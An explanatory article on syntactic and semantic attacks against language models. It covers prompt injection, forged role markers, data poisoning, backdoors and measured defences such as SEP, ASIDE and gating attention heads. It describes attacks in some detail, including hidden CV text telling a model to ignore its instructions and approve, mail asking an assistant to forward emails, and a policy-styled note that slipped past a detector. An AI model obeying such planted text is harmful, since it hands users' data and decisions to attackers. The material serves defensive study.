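# Syntactic and semantic attacks on AI systems, and what they change for data, supply-chain and runtime security

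## What do "syntactic" and "semantic" attacks mean?

In many attacks on computer systems, the attacker types, sends or publishes input that causes harm when the system processes it. A syntactic attack relies on the form of the input, such as a stray punctuation mark that changes how a program reads a command, while a semantic attack relies on the input's meaning. The distinction goes back to writing on warfare and network security in the 1990s. It has returned with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take ordinary prose as input and increasingly act on it by sending emails, editing files or running other software.

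Two inputs show the difference. The first goes into the username box of a website. The program behind the box builds a query in SQL, a database language, by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. An attacker types a quotation mark, which closes the name early, and then a command to delete the table of users. The database runs the command because it is now a valid part of the query. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes this as the classic form of SQL injection.

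The second input is an email from a stranger. Its recipient uses a language-model assistant that reads incoming mail and can send mail. The message contains a sentence politely asking the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address. The spelling, grammar and file format are all correct. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the emails. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this scenario in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

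The two cases differ in what a check would have to compute to tell hostile input from legitimate input. For the username, software can parse the finished query by the rules of SQL and compare its structure with the one the programmer intended, a single query with a single name in the slot. If the typed text extends beyond the slot, the check rejects it. The check needs no information about the visitor or about what deleting a table would mean for the business.

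No such check exists for the email. Suppose the mailbox's owner types exactly the same sentence to the assistant on another day. The string is legitimate in one case and an attack in the other. A check that looks only at the string must classify both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. To do better, it needs information outside the string: what the owner wants, what will happen to the emails, or the sentence's provenance (the record of who supplied it and how it reached the system).

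A syntactic attack is one that a check on the input's form can in principle distinguish from legitimate input, without interpreting the input. A semantic attack uses well-formed input and does harm through what the input says or what it causes the system to believe or do. Syntactic attacks can still succeed in practice. SQL injection plagued websites for years, although programmers could have prevented it by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command. The terms describe the attack rather than the target, so a language model can face both kinds. Some attacks on language models use near-gibberish found by a search program, which a check on form might catch.

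### Where the terms come from

In *What Is Information Warfare?*, Martin Libicki (1995), an analyst at the US National Defense University, divided information warfare into seven forms. He placed semantic attacks under cyberwarfare, the least tractable form, which he called a grab bag of futuristic scenarios. In his account, hacking makes a system fail and stop operating, whereas a system under semantic attack keeps operating but "will generate answers at variance with reality". The attack works only if users continue to think the system is operating correctly.

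One of his examples was a nuclear power system that monitors seismic activity. An attacker who fools the sensors into detecting an earthquake can make it shut down. He also imagined a "health server" that would poll physicians for case histories and keep recalculating how well each drug works. Someone who fed it bad data could make one remedy look less effective than it is, or give another benefits it doesn't have. A similar server for loans would judge a bank's soundness by how much business it received, so phony transactions could make an unsound bank look trustworthy and attract real money.

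Libicki did not find the prospect very alarming. Few such servers existed, and he expected designers to have worked out safeguards by the time more did. He mentioned several types of sensor in different places, digital signatures (cryptographic marks that show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it), and enough human oversight to weed out data that a computer would accept but a person would recognise as phony. Relying on human oversight is hard to reconcile with his remark, just before, that fraud in cyberspace can happen faster than human oversight can detect it. His closing table on the effectiveness of each form of warfare lists semantic attacks as "Too soon to tell."

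The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the idea to a wider audience in October 2000 with *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*. He described a sequence of physical, syntactic and semantic attacks, and credited the scheme to an essay by Libicki on the future of warfare. Physical attacks target computers, wires and electronics, and engineers mostly know how to cope with them by building in redundancy. Syntactic attacks target the operating logic of computers and networks through flaws in software, cryptography or protocols. Schneier did not think defenders had solved these, and he conceded a bad track record against them in a shorter version for Communications of the ACM. Semantic attacks, his third wave, target the way people assign meaning to content.

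His example was a hoax from August 25, 2000, when the press-release service Internet Wire received a forged email that seemed to come from the company Emulex. It announced that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. All the computers involved worked correctly, but Internet Wire posted the release without verifying its origin or contents, and several financial news services and websites passed it on. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, erasing $2.54 billion of market value, which returned within hours once the hoax was exposed. The execution was so amateurish that the authorities had a suspect in less than a day.

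Schneier then extended the idea from people to computers, which he thought would make such attacks even more serious. A program accepts a much narrower range of input than a person making the same decision would have, and it cannot ask for corroboration when something looks odd. He pointed out that people with preprogrammed sell orders lost the most in the Emulex hoax. Part of this reasoning is now out of date, since a language model with a search function can look for a second source. But in 2000 the forged release could trigger a sell order only through the share price, whereas a language model reads the release itself.

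Schneier disagreed with Libicki about digital signatures. He counted them among the "cryptographic magic wands" that could not solve the problem, because semantic attacks target the reader. The Emulex case illustrates this poorly, since the release was a forgery and a working signature check at Internet Wire would probably have exposed it. The same essay has a better example. On September 6, 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged 33 companies and individuals with internet fraud, which included posting false information on message boards. A signature on such a post would have confirmed who wrote it but not whether it was true.

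Schneier's syntactic class also includes attacks that a test based on inspecting inputs would exclude. He counted denial-of-service attacks as syntactic, and a flood of ordinary requests can bring down a server even if every request is well formed.

Practitioners now apply the contrast to language models. For example, Dell's *How to Protect Data and Models in the Generative AI Era* describes a threat model that "moves from syntax to semantics".

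### Two senses of "semantic"

Libicki and Schneier both wrote about false content that a person or program takes to be true, such as a sensor reading, a case history or a press release. A language model can also carry out content as a command. People now use "semantic" for both kinds of attack, but the two need separate treatment.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes a harmless example of false content. He posted an article on his low-traffic personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It cited the results of a South Dakota contest and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating its claims as fact when people asked. By his account, the hoax relied only on the software treating a false page as a source, not on any instruction to the software.

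In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example of content that works as a command. He imagines a recruiter's system that gives a language model each candidate's CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. Even if every fact in the CV is true, the attack does harm because the model treats part of the CV as an order.

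Success against one kind of attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop the other. A system that could verify every factual claim it read would have rejected the hot-dog contest story, but fact-checking would give it no grounds for rejecting the instruction in the CV, because an instruction is neither true nor false. A system that never followed instructions in a document would score the CV on its merits but still name Germain as the hot-dog champion.

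In practice, each kind of attack can lead to the other. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes planted instructions that make a search assistant summarise a document wrongly or hide certain sources. The model follows a command, and the person reading the summary ends up with a false belief. Conversely, an assistant that handles invoices might read a false notice that a supplier has changed banks and pay the wrong account without being told to.

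Official terminology doesn't draw the distinction clearly either. NIST classifies poisoning a "knowledge base" (the documents a system consults before answering) as a technique of indirect prompt injection, but a planted document can change an answer just by stating something false.

### How text reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once.

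The results depend on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more selective dataset to adapt the model to a task or a way of responding.

A company that builds a product on a trained model typically writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before everything else in the context window. Many products add retrieval, in which a search component finds documents relevant to the user's question and copies their text into the context window, so the model can use material that was not in its training data. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that sends an email or runs a search. The model produces text that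 names the tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software carries out the request. An agent is a language model that can act through tools. The software around it repeatedly prompts the model, carries out the tool request that comes back, and adds the result to the context window for the next prompt.

The mail assistant from the beginning is a small agent of this kind. When its owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software combines the system prompt, the owner's request and the text of the new messages, including the stranger's sentence, into one sequence of tokens. If the model then outputs a request to forward emails, the software will execute it as if the owner had asked.

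Prompt injection occurs when a model is given text to process and follows it as an instruction. Willison proposed the name in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted his first examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained a direction to output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. It did so even after he added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into a single string. On September 15, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to post absurdities and, in one case, its own instructions.

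In those early cases the attacker typed straight into the system, which makes them direct prompt injection. A jailbreak, in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce, is closely related. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not use the system directly but places the text in a web page, email, file or tool result. Greshake and colleagues introduced that term in 2023 and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer the model even when that text was invisible to the user. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed. In a direct attack the user is the attacker, but NIST points out that in an indirect attack the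 user is often the victim.

Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone deploys it. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a specific trigger is present, such as a chosen phrase in the user's request. Attackers can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker who controls the weights can also build one in directly and then offer the model to others.

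Libicki's example of a health server that learned from whatever physicians reported to it was an early description of data poisoning. The hot-dog hoax was probably not data poisoning, although Schneier (2026) discussed it in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Developers do not retrain large models overnight, so a page that turns up in answers within 24 hours has most likely come in through retrieval. A search component can drop a bad page as soon as someone spots it, but a falsehood learned in training stays in the model's weights until further training changes them.

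## Why does the cure for SQL injection not carry over to prompt injection?

Passing the visitor's text separately from the command prevents SQL injection because a database follows a fixed grammar. A language model has no such grammar to keep instructions and data apart. It learns from examples which parts of its input to follow as instructions, and an attacker who writes part of the input can influence which parts it follows.

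### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a bank's website looks up a customer's balance with the query below. The program replaces the bracketed words with whatever the visitor types.

```
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '[typed text]'
```

Before running a query, the database parses it, which means working out from the rules of SQL how its parts fit together. The result is a parse tree. If the visitor types Alice, the tree contains one condition, that the name equals "Alice". An attacker instead types a quotation mark, the SQL keyword OR, and most of a comparison that is always true, leaving the programmer's own closing quotation mark to complete it. The tree then has a different shape:

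```
Visitor types Alice          Attacker's text

condition                    condition
  name = "Alice"               OR
                                 name = ""
                                 (a comparison that is always true)
```

Every row in the table satisfies the second comparison, so the database returns every customer's balance.

In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Zhendong Su and Gary Wassermann defined the attack by this change of structure. An input is a command injection if the finished query is valid but the input is not a complete unit of the query's parse tree. "Alice" is a complete unit because it is the content of one text value. The attacker's text includes the end of one value, an operator and part of a second comparison, and no branch of the tree contains exactly that text. A program can run this test if it knows which characters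 came from the visitor, so Su and Wassermann marked the visitor's text before it entered the query and kept the marks until parsing.

A parameterised query makes the test unnecessary. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder:

```
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses this query with the question mark as an empty slot for a value. The typed text arrives separately and fills the slot after the parse tree is fixed. If the attacker sends the same text as before, the database searches for a customer whose name consists of a quotation mark, the word OR and a comparison, and finds no match.

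David C compares this with a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by its purpose and enforces the tags. In both cases the system keeps data and instructions apart, whatever the data contains. He adds that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that better defaults made them rare on websites only after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

The guarantee covers only the structure of the query. If Alice types Bob's name and the website never checks who is logged in, a parameterised query will correctly return Bob's balance to Alice. Preventing that requires a rule about which data each user may see.

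### A CV inside a language model

In David C's example, a model scores a CV that contains hidden text. The model's processing has no equivalent of the empty slot in a parameterised query.

A developer may pass the recruiter's instruction and the CV in separate fields, but the server joins them into a single sequence before the model processes anything. The server usually adds role markers, which label each part of the text as system instructions, a user's message or a tool's output. A program called a tokenizer then converts the sequence into tokens.

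The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a table with one entry per token. The word "approve" therefore gets the same embedding whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. The model also uses each token's position in the sequence, but the position doesn't identify who wrote the token.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a query vector q. For that position and every earlier one, it computes a key vector and a value vector, which together make up the tables K and V. Its output is

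softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. The product of q and K gives every position a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the value vectors with those weights. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

A head might give a weight of 0.4 to the recruiter's instruction and 0.3 to the hidden sentence in the CV, and both then contribute to the same sum. The model never has to consult a record of who wrote which words. The developer also can't set the weights on the CV to zero everywhere, because the model has to use the CV to score it.

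David C says that inside a model there is only ever a "next token". A database uses separate operations to execute commands and store values, but a model performs the same calculation on an instruction and on a CV. Any difference in how it treats them has to come from what it learned in training.

### Role markers are learned conventions

Role markers tell the model where the CV begins and ends, but the model learns what they mean from examples, as it does for other tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and delimiters as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

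One weakness is that outsiders can imitate the markers. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers wrapped their instructions in a model's own markers. This raised the attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions.

Zhan and colleagues investigated why forged markers work. Many models have a single reserved token for each genuine marker. When the same characters appear in a tool result, the tokenizer can convert them into either that reserved token or several ordinary tokens, and the company running the model decides which. The researchers compared the two tokenizations on InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts an attack as successful if the agent calls the tool the attacker named. They controlled for the extra tokens needed to spell out a marker.

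Spelling out the markers reduced the share of successful attacks by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open-weight model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was 8 points because, in its written reasoning, the model interpreted the text as the start of a new turn. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points.

Forging a reserved token is a syntactic attack by the definitions used here. The server inserts the genuine markers, so it can tell them from forged copies in outside text, such as a CV, without interpreting the text. Encoding outside text with only ordinary tokens resembles escaping quotation marks before pasting text into a query. A standard option encodes text this way, but it protects only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging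 Face, a site for sharing models, had configurations that left the markers around tool output unprotected.

Even complete coverage would give less protection than escaping does in SQL. A database parser either recognises a character as a quotation mark or doesn't, whereas a model works with vectors, which can be more or less similar. On Llama 3.1, replacing the reserved token with the ordinary token whose vector was closest to it restored the attack, and an attacker who searched for such substitutes found them on three of the four model families. The CV attack doesn't need a forged marker, only a sentence asking for approval.

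Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether genuine markers determine how a model represents text internally. They placed each of a set of web text passages under five role markers, then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the words were the same under every marker, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

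The researchers applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The conversation included the model's own written reasoning, and with the correct markers the probes gave that text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user, so the style of the text had outweighed the marker.

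A probe can pick up information that the model does not use, so these figures alone would not explain prompt injection. But Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% when the probes detected the least confusion between roles to 70% when they detected the most.

The two studies differ on how much markers matter. Zhan and colleagues found that a forged marker's effect came mostly from the reserved token in three model families, while Ye and colleagues found that style overrides even genuine markers. They tested different things, and both results fit a model that infers roles from several cues at once. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports two more cues, the type of task and how close the text is to the beginning of the input. An attacker who writes a document controls its style and the task it describes, and sometimes its position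 in the input.

### The confused deputy

The Alice and Bob example, in which the query is correct but the wrong person benefits, belongs to an older class of security problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also tell it which file to save debugging output in. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

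The compiler acted for two parties, the system's operators and the user, and it used the operators' permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy proposed tying permissions to requests. The user would have to pass the compiler an unforgeable reference that identifies the file and grants access to it, instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file would have no such reference to pass.

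David C argues that prompt injection is closer to the confused deputy problem than to SQL injection. A job candidate can't approve their own application, but the recruiter's system can, and the hidden text gets the system to use its authority for the candidate. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's repair depends on knowing which party each request comes from, but a model computes its output, such as an approval or a request to send an email, from weighted sums over everything in the context window, and nothing attached to that output identifies the text that caused it.

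He concludes that developers should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every mitigation and should limit what a manipulated model can do, mainly through controls outside the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be a good fit for it.

The practical advice seems sound, but the word "inherently" needs more support than the next-token argument provides. A model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data could still learn a very reliable one. Models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, and they rarely confuse the two. David C says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be mitigated the way SQL injection was. A stronger claim would need an argument that no amount of training can make the learned distinction perfect.

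### The inseparability theorem

In a June 2026 preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar claim to have proved this for models that pass trusted instructions and untrusted content through the same embedding table and layers.

Their argument begins with provenance. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to choose whichever source produces that vector more often. The observer will still be wrong whenever the vector came from the less likely source. Adding up those cases gives the minimum error:

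minimum error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical, so the observer can only guess and is wrong half the time. It is 1 if they have no overlap, so the observer can always be right. At a distance of 0.98, the minimum error rate is half of 0.02, or 1%.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the distributions overlap. For single tokens, they do. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using the tokenizers of three model families. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. When tokens were weighted by how often they occur, the two distributions shared 52% to 55% of their probability. By the formula, an observer who saw one token without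 context would be wrong about its source at least 26% to 27% of the time.

The next step in the proof is that untrusted text influences the model's decisions through attention, which is unavoidable if the model is to read a CV at all. The last step is that anyone can express the same content in endlessly many ways, for example in another encoding or with look-alike characters, while training covers only finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

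The conclusion has several weaknesses. A model's later layers work with contextual vectors, which combine information from the surrounding text, rather than with single tokens in isolation. For these vectors, the preprint lists overlap as an assumption. As supporting evidence, the researchers measured the distance between vectors from system prompts and vectors from user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. On their scale, the distance rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. These distances can't be converted into an amount of overlap, because two sets of vectors can be a moderate distance apart and not overlap at all. The system prompts and user messages also differ in topic and style, so the measurement does not isolate the effect of who wrote them.

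Provenance is also fully recoverable in the simple case where the server encodes outside text so that it can never contain a genuine role marker. A few lines of ordinary code can then read the markers and identify the source of every token. Pant and colleagues dismiss markers as forgeable, but experiments by Zhan and colleagues show that whether they can be forged depends on a tokenizer setting the defender controls. The remaining difficulty is getting the model to act on the source information.

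The step about training also has a gap. Correct behaviour on finitely many examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on all the others, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply that the model fails on any of them. The proof's claim that the model fails on some pair of inputs therefore doesn't follow. The argument supports only the conclusion that training alone can't certify a model as safe, which is true of any skill a neural network learns from examples.

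Even a valid proof that a perfect defense is impossible would not show how often attacks succeed, because a defense that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten billion are both imperfect. The 1% in the worked example is an average over ordinary text, so it does not predict the rate of successful attacks either. An attacker chooses the text, and a model that misjudges the source of a sentence may still not follow the instruction in it.

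Pant and colleagues exclude some designs from the theorem, namely models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose typed attention blocks untrusted positions from influencing certain computations, and systems in which an external policy engine decides whether an action may run. They present the theorem as an argument for designs like these.

The most serious problem is the property the theorem is about, which Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. It requires the model to make the same decisions about refusing requests, using tools, routing and writing to memory when two untrusted inputs have the same meaning. In the strict version they use, two inputs have the same meaning if they differ only in encoding or in added meaningless strings.

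Semantic-faithful control requires a model to behave consistently across encodings. A secure system may well need that consistency, but it does not amount to resisting prompt injection. A model could approve every candidate whose CV asks for approval, whether in plain English or another encoding, and still satisfy the property perfectly, because its decisions depend only on meaning. A model that ignored the plain request but obeyed an encoded one would violate the property.

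Published attacks have produced violations. The preprint cites a 2023 study in which researchers used a search program to find near-meaningless strings that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The preprint's own behavioural test produced none. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The wording and length of the replies changed, but the researchers acknowledge that this is not a violation under their strict definition. How well models separate instructions from data therefore still has to be measured.

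### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this separation. The test inserts a short extra instruction, called a probe (unrelated to the classifiers of the same name), either among the model's instructions or in the data it has to process. A model with good separation carries out the probe when it appears among the instructions and treats it as text when it appears in the data.

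In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question. Each test item has a giveaway word of this kind, so the researchers can score any model from its outputs alone:

separation score = (items with the giveaway word only when the probe is an instruction) ÷ (all items with the giveaway word when the probe is an instruction)

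A second score, utility, is the share of all items in which the model answers the probe when it is a genuine instruction. Without it, a model that ignored every instruction could look safe.

The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items built from 30 types of task. The researchers tested nine models, with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They also tried to improve the scores by choosing the best of several prompts that explain which part is data, and by fine-tuning the open-weight models. The table shows five of the nine models.

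| Model | Separation, no mitigation | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no mitigation | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

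More capable models were not better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 without mitigation, and Gemma 7B lower than Gemma 2B. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do two tasks at once and so leave the probe unanswered, which raises their score without showing better separation. Fine-tuning raised the separation score of every open-weight model in the study above 93%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

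These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Developers train chat models to respond to users, so a model that answers a question in the user's message is partly doing what it was trained to do. GPT-4 helped write the dataset, which may have improved its result with the best prompt, but even with that prompt it carried out hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data. The probes are harmless trivia questions placed at random, so a high score does not show how a model would respond to text written to deceive it.

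Zverev and colleagues concluded that the solution would probably require changes to the design of models rather than more prompting or fine-tuning.

### Building the separation into the model

Three of the same researchers worked on such a design, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which changes how a model represents data from the start. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃). The word "approve" in a CV therefore has a different vector from the same word in the recruiter's instruction, and nothing the candidate writes can prevent the rotation.

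The researchers applied this to six open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores on SEP were higher than for standard versions trained the same way, by 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 44.1 for Mistral 7B, and amounts in between for the other models. Average success rates for indirect prompt injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of attacks in ordinary text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on one with attacks in code. On another benchmark they fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on a harder version of it from 45% to 36%.

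To check the cause, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often.

ASIDE is also a useful test of the inseparability argument, since Pant and colleagues cite it as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. A simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in an ASIDE model with 100% accuracy from the first layer. In a standard model, the tokens also became reliably separable, but only after several layers, which casts some doubt on the assumption that contextual vectors overlap. Yet attacks on ASIDE models still succeeded at average rates of up to 36%, so the models sometimes followed the data even though their representations distinguished it from instructions.

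The tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange, while agents work through many steps and face attackers who adapt. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for multi-step agents and for adaptive attackers. Three of ASIDE's developers were on the team. When the team adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the resulting model mostly failed to produce usable tool calls, completing about 10% of tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks.

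Their own method, Heads of Security, acts on attention. The software labels tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the role markers. For each type of token, each attention head learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight the head gives to those tokens. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the recruiter's instruction and the hidden sentence. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the split becomes 91% to 9%. Heads involved in following instructions can give the CV little weight while other heads still attend to it. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers.

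Shilov and colleagues tested Heads of Security with an adaptive attack. They trained a separate language model by trial and error to rewrite an attacker's goal into text that the target model would follow, then measured the share of new goals it achieved. Against gpt-oss-20b, the best attacker succeeded on 97% of goals with no defence, 85% with the fine-tuning defence SecAlign, and 10% with Heads of Security. Against Llama 3.3, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

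The low figures may partly reflect a weak attacker. An attacker that learns by trial and error needs some successes to learn from, and the one trained directly against the defended gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts. The strongest attacker against Heads of Security had been trained against SecAlign.

A second attack, with full access to the model's weights, searched for a string of 120 tokens to add to the planted text, and did not depend on occasional successes in the same way. It needed about three times as much computation to succeed on half the test cases against Heads of Security as against the undefended model. The attack therefore remains feasible with more computation, whereas more computation does not make a parameterised query less secure.

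The gates also have drawbacks. With no attack present, the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 completed on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, fell from 33.7% to 18.3%, although the other benchmarks showed little or no loss. A model that is less influenced by hostile text is also less likely to warn anyone about it. In a test on emails with planted instructions, gpt-oss-20b flagged the attack 11% of the time before the change and 3% after it.

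Both designs depend on correct labels from the surrounding software, and neither can protect against false qualifications in a CV. Shilov and colleagues add that some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions from outside sources. Someone who asks an agent to install a software package wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. A model that treated the guide strictly as data could not do the job.

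## Can filters or training make a model ignore hostile text?

A company that builds on another firm's model can screen text before the model processes it, mark the text as untrusted, or choose a model trained by its developer to ignore planted instructions. It usually cannot rotate the model's embeddings or add gates to its attention heads. Screening, marking and training stop many attacks, and the newest models resist most of the attacks that developers report testing. These defences have done much worse against attackers who study a particular defence and keep revising their text until it works.

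### Inputs that depend on form

A planted instruction is often an ordinary sentence that has been hidden or disguised. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested nine ways of planting one in a CV. The sentence could be the same colour as the background, in a font of size zero, in a hidden or off-page element, or in a comment or metadata field that the page does not display. It could also have invisible characters between its letters, or use letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The ninth method was to leave the sentence visible.

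Software can undo the concealment of hostile text by normalising the input, which means converting it to a standard form before using it. Barach's filter keeps only the text that a browser would display, deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with Latin ones. None of these steps requires interpreting the text, so this kind of concealment is syntactic by the definitions used here. A companion detector flagged all 64 CVs with concealed instructions in a synthetic test set.

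Normalisation removes a hostile instruction if it deletes the hidden element containing it, but stripping invisible characters from an instruction leaves the instruction readable. Encoded instructions can also survive. Base64, for example, rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and capable models can decode it. A filter can decode standard schemes too, but it can't cover every scheme an attacker might describe to the model.

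Optimised nonsense suffixes are harder to normalise. A search program tries replacements for the tokens at the end of a prompt and keeps those that make the response it wants more probable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give the cost of one well-known method as 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries for a suffix of 20 tokens. The result usually looks like gibberish, so a filter can measure how improbable it is. The standard measure is perplexity, computed from the probability that a language model gives to each of the n tokens in a text:

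perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Random strings have a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, but so do part numbers and badly scanned pages. An attacker can also make the search favour readable suffixes, which have a lower perplexity.

Small image perturbations give a filter even less to check, because every changed pixel still has a valid value. The attacker changes pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misidentifies the picture. Compressing or resizing the image may destroy one perturbation, but an attacker who knows about that step can search for another that survives it.

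Some attacks on models don't work through meaning. A string that is meaningless to a reader, or noise that no viewer can see, can change a model's output because of how the model's calculations respond to particular numbers. A perturbed image is neither a syntactic nor a semantic attack, because it is a valid picture that conveys no new message.

Most attackers may still find ordinary language more practical. Some searches for attacks use a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. Nasr and colleagues describe these searches as unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

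### Word lists and trained classifiers

A word-list filter removes incoming text that matches known phrases or patterns. Barach tested such a filter by passing its output to a simulated CV screener, which follows any instruction it recognises unless the text is inside a marked data block. With phrase matching alone, 61.1% of 72 attacks still changed the result. Adding normalisation reduced this to 16.7%, or 12 attacks. The test set contained the same number of reworded instructions that were left visible, broken up by invisible characters or spelled with lookalike letters. Normalisation leaves a readable sentence in all three cases.

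Barach argues that applicants face a dilemma. They can get an instruction past the phrase list by rewording it, but they can get it past the concealment checks only by leaving it visible, and then a recruiter may read it. The dilemma depends on a person looking at the document, and a person may never see a web page that an agent opens during a search.

A trained classifier replaces the list with a learned score. Developers typically fine-tune a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks so that it outputs the probability that a new text is an attack. The system blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A classifier can recognise new wordings that resemble its training examples, but it has trouble with attacks that resemble legitimate business text. Nasr and colleagues got past one detector with a note that presented deleting a file as a routine requirement of company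 policy. A real company could send such a note, so a threshold strict enough to catch it would block genuine ones too.

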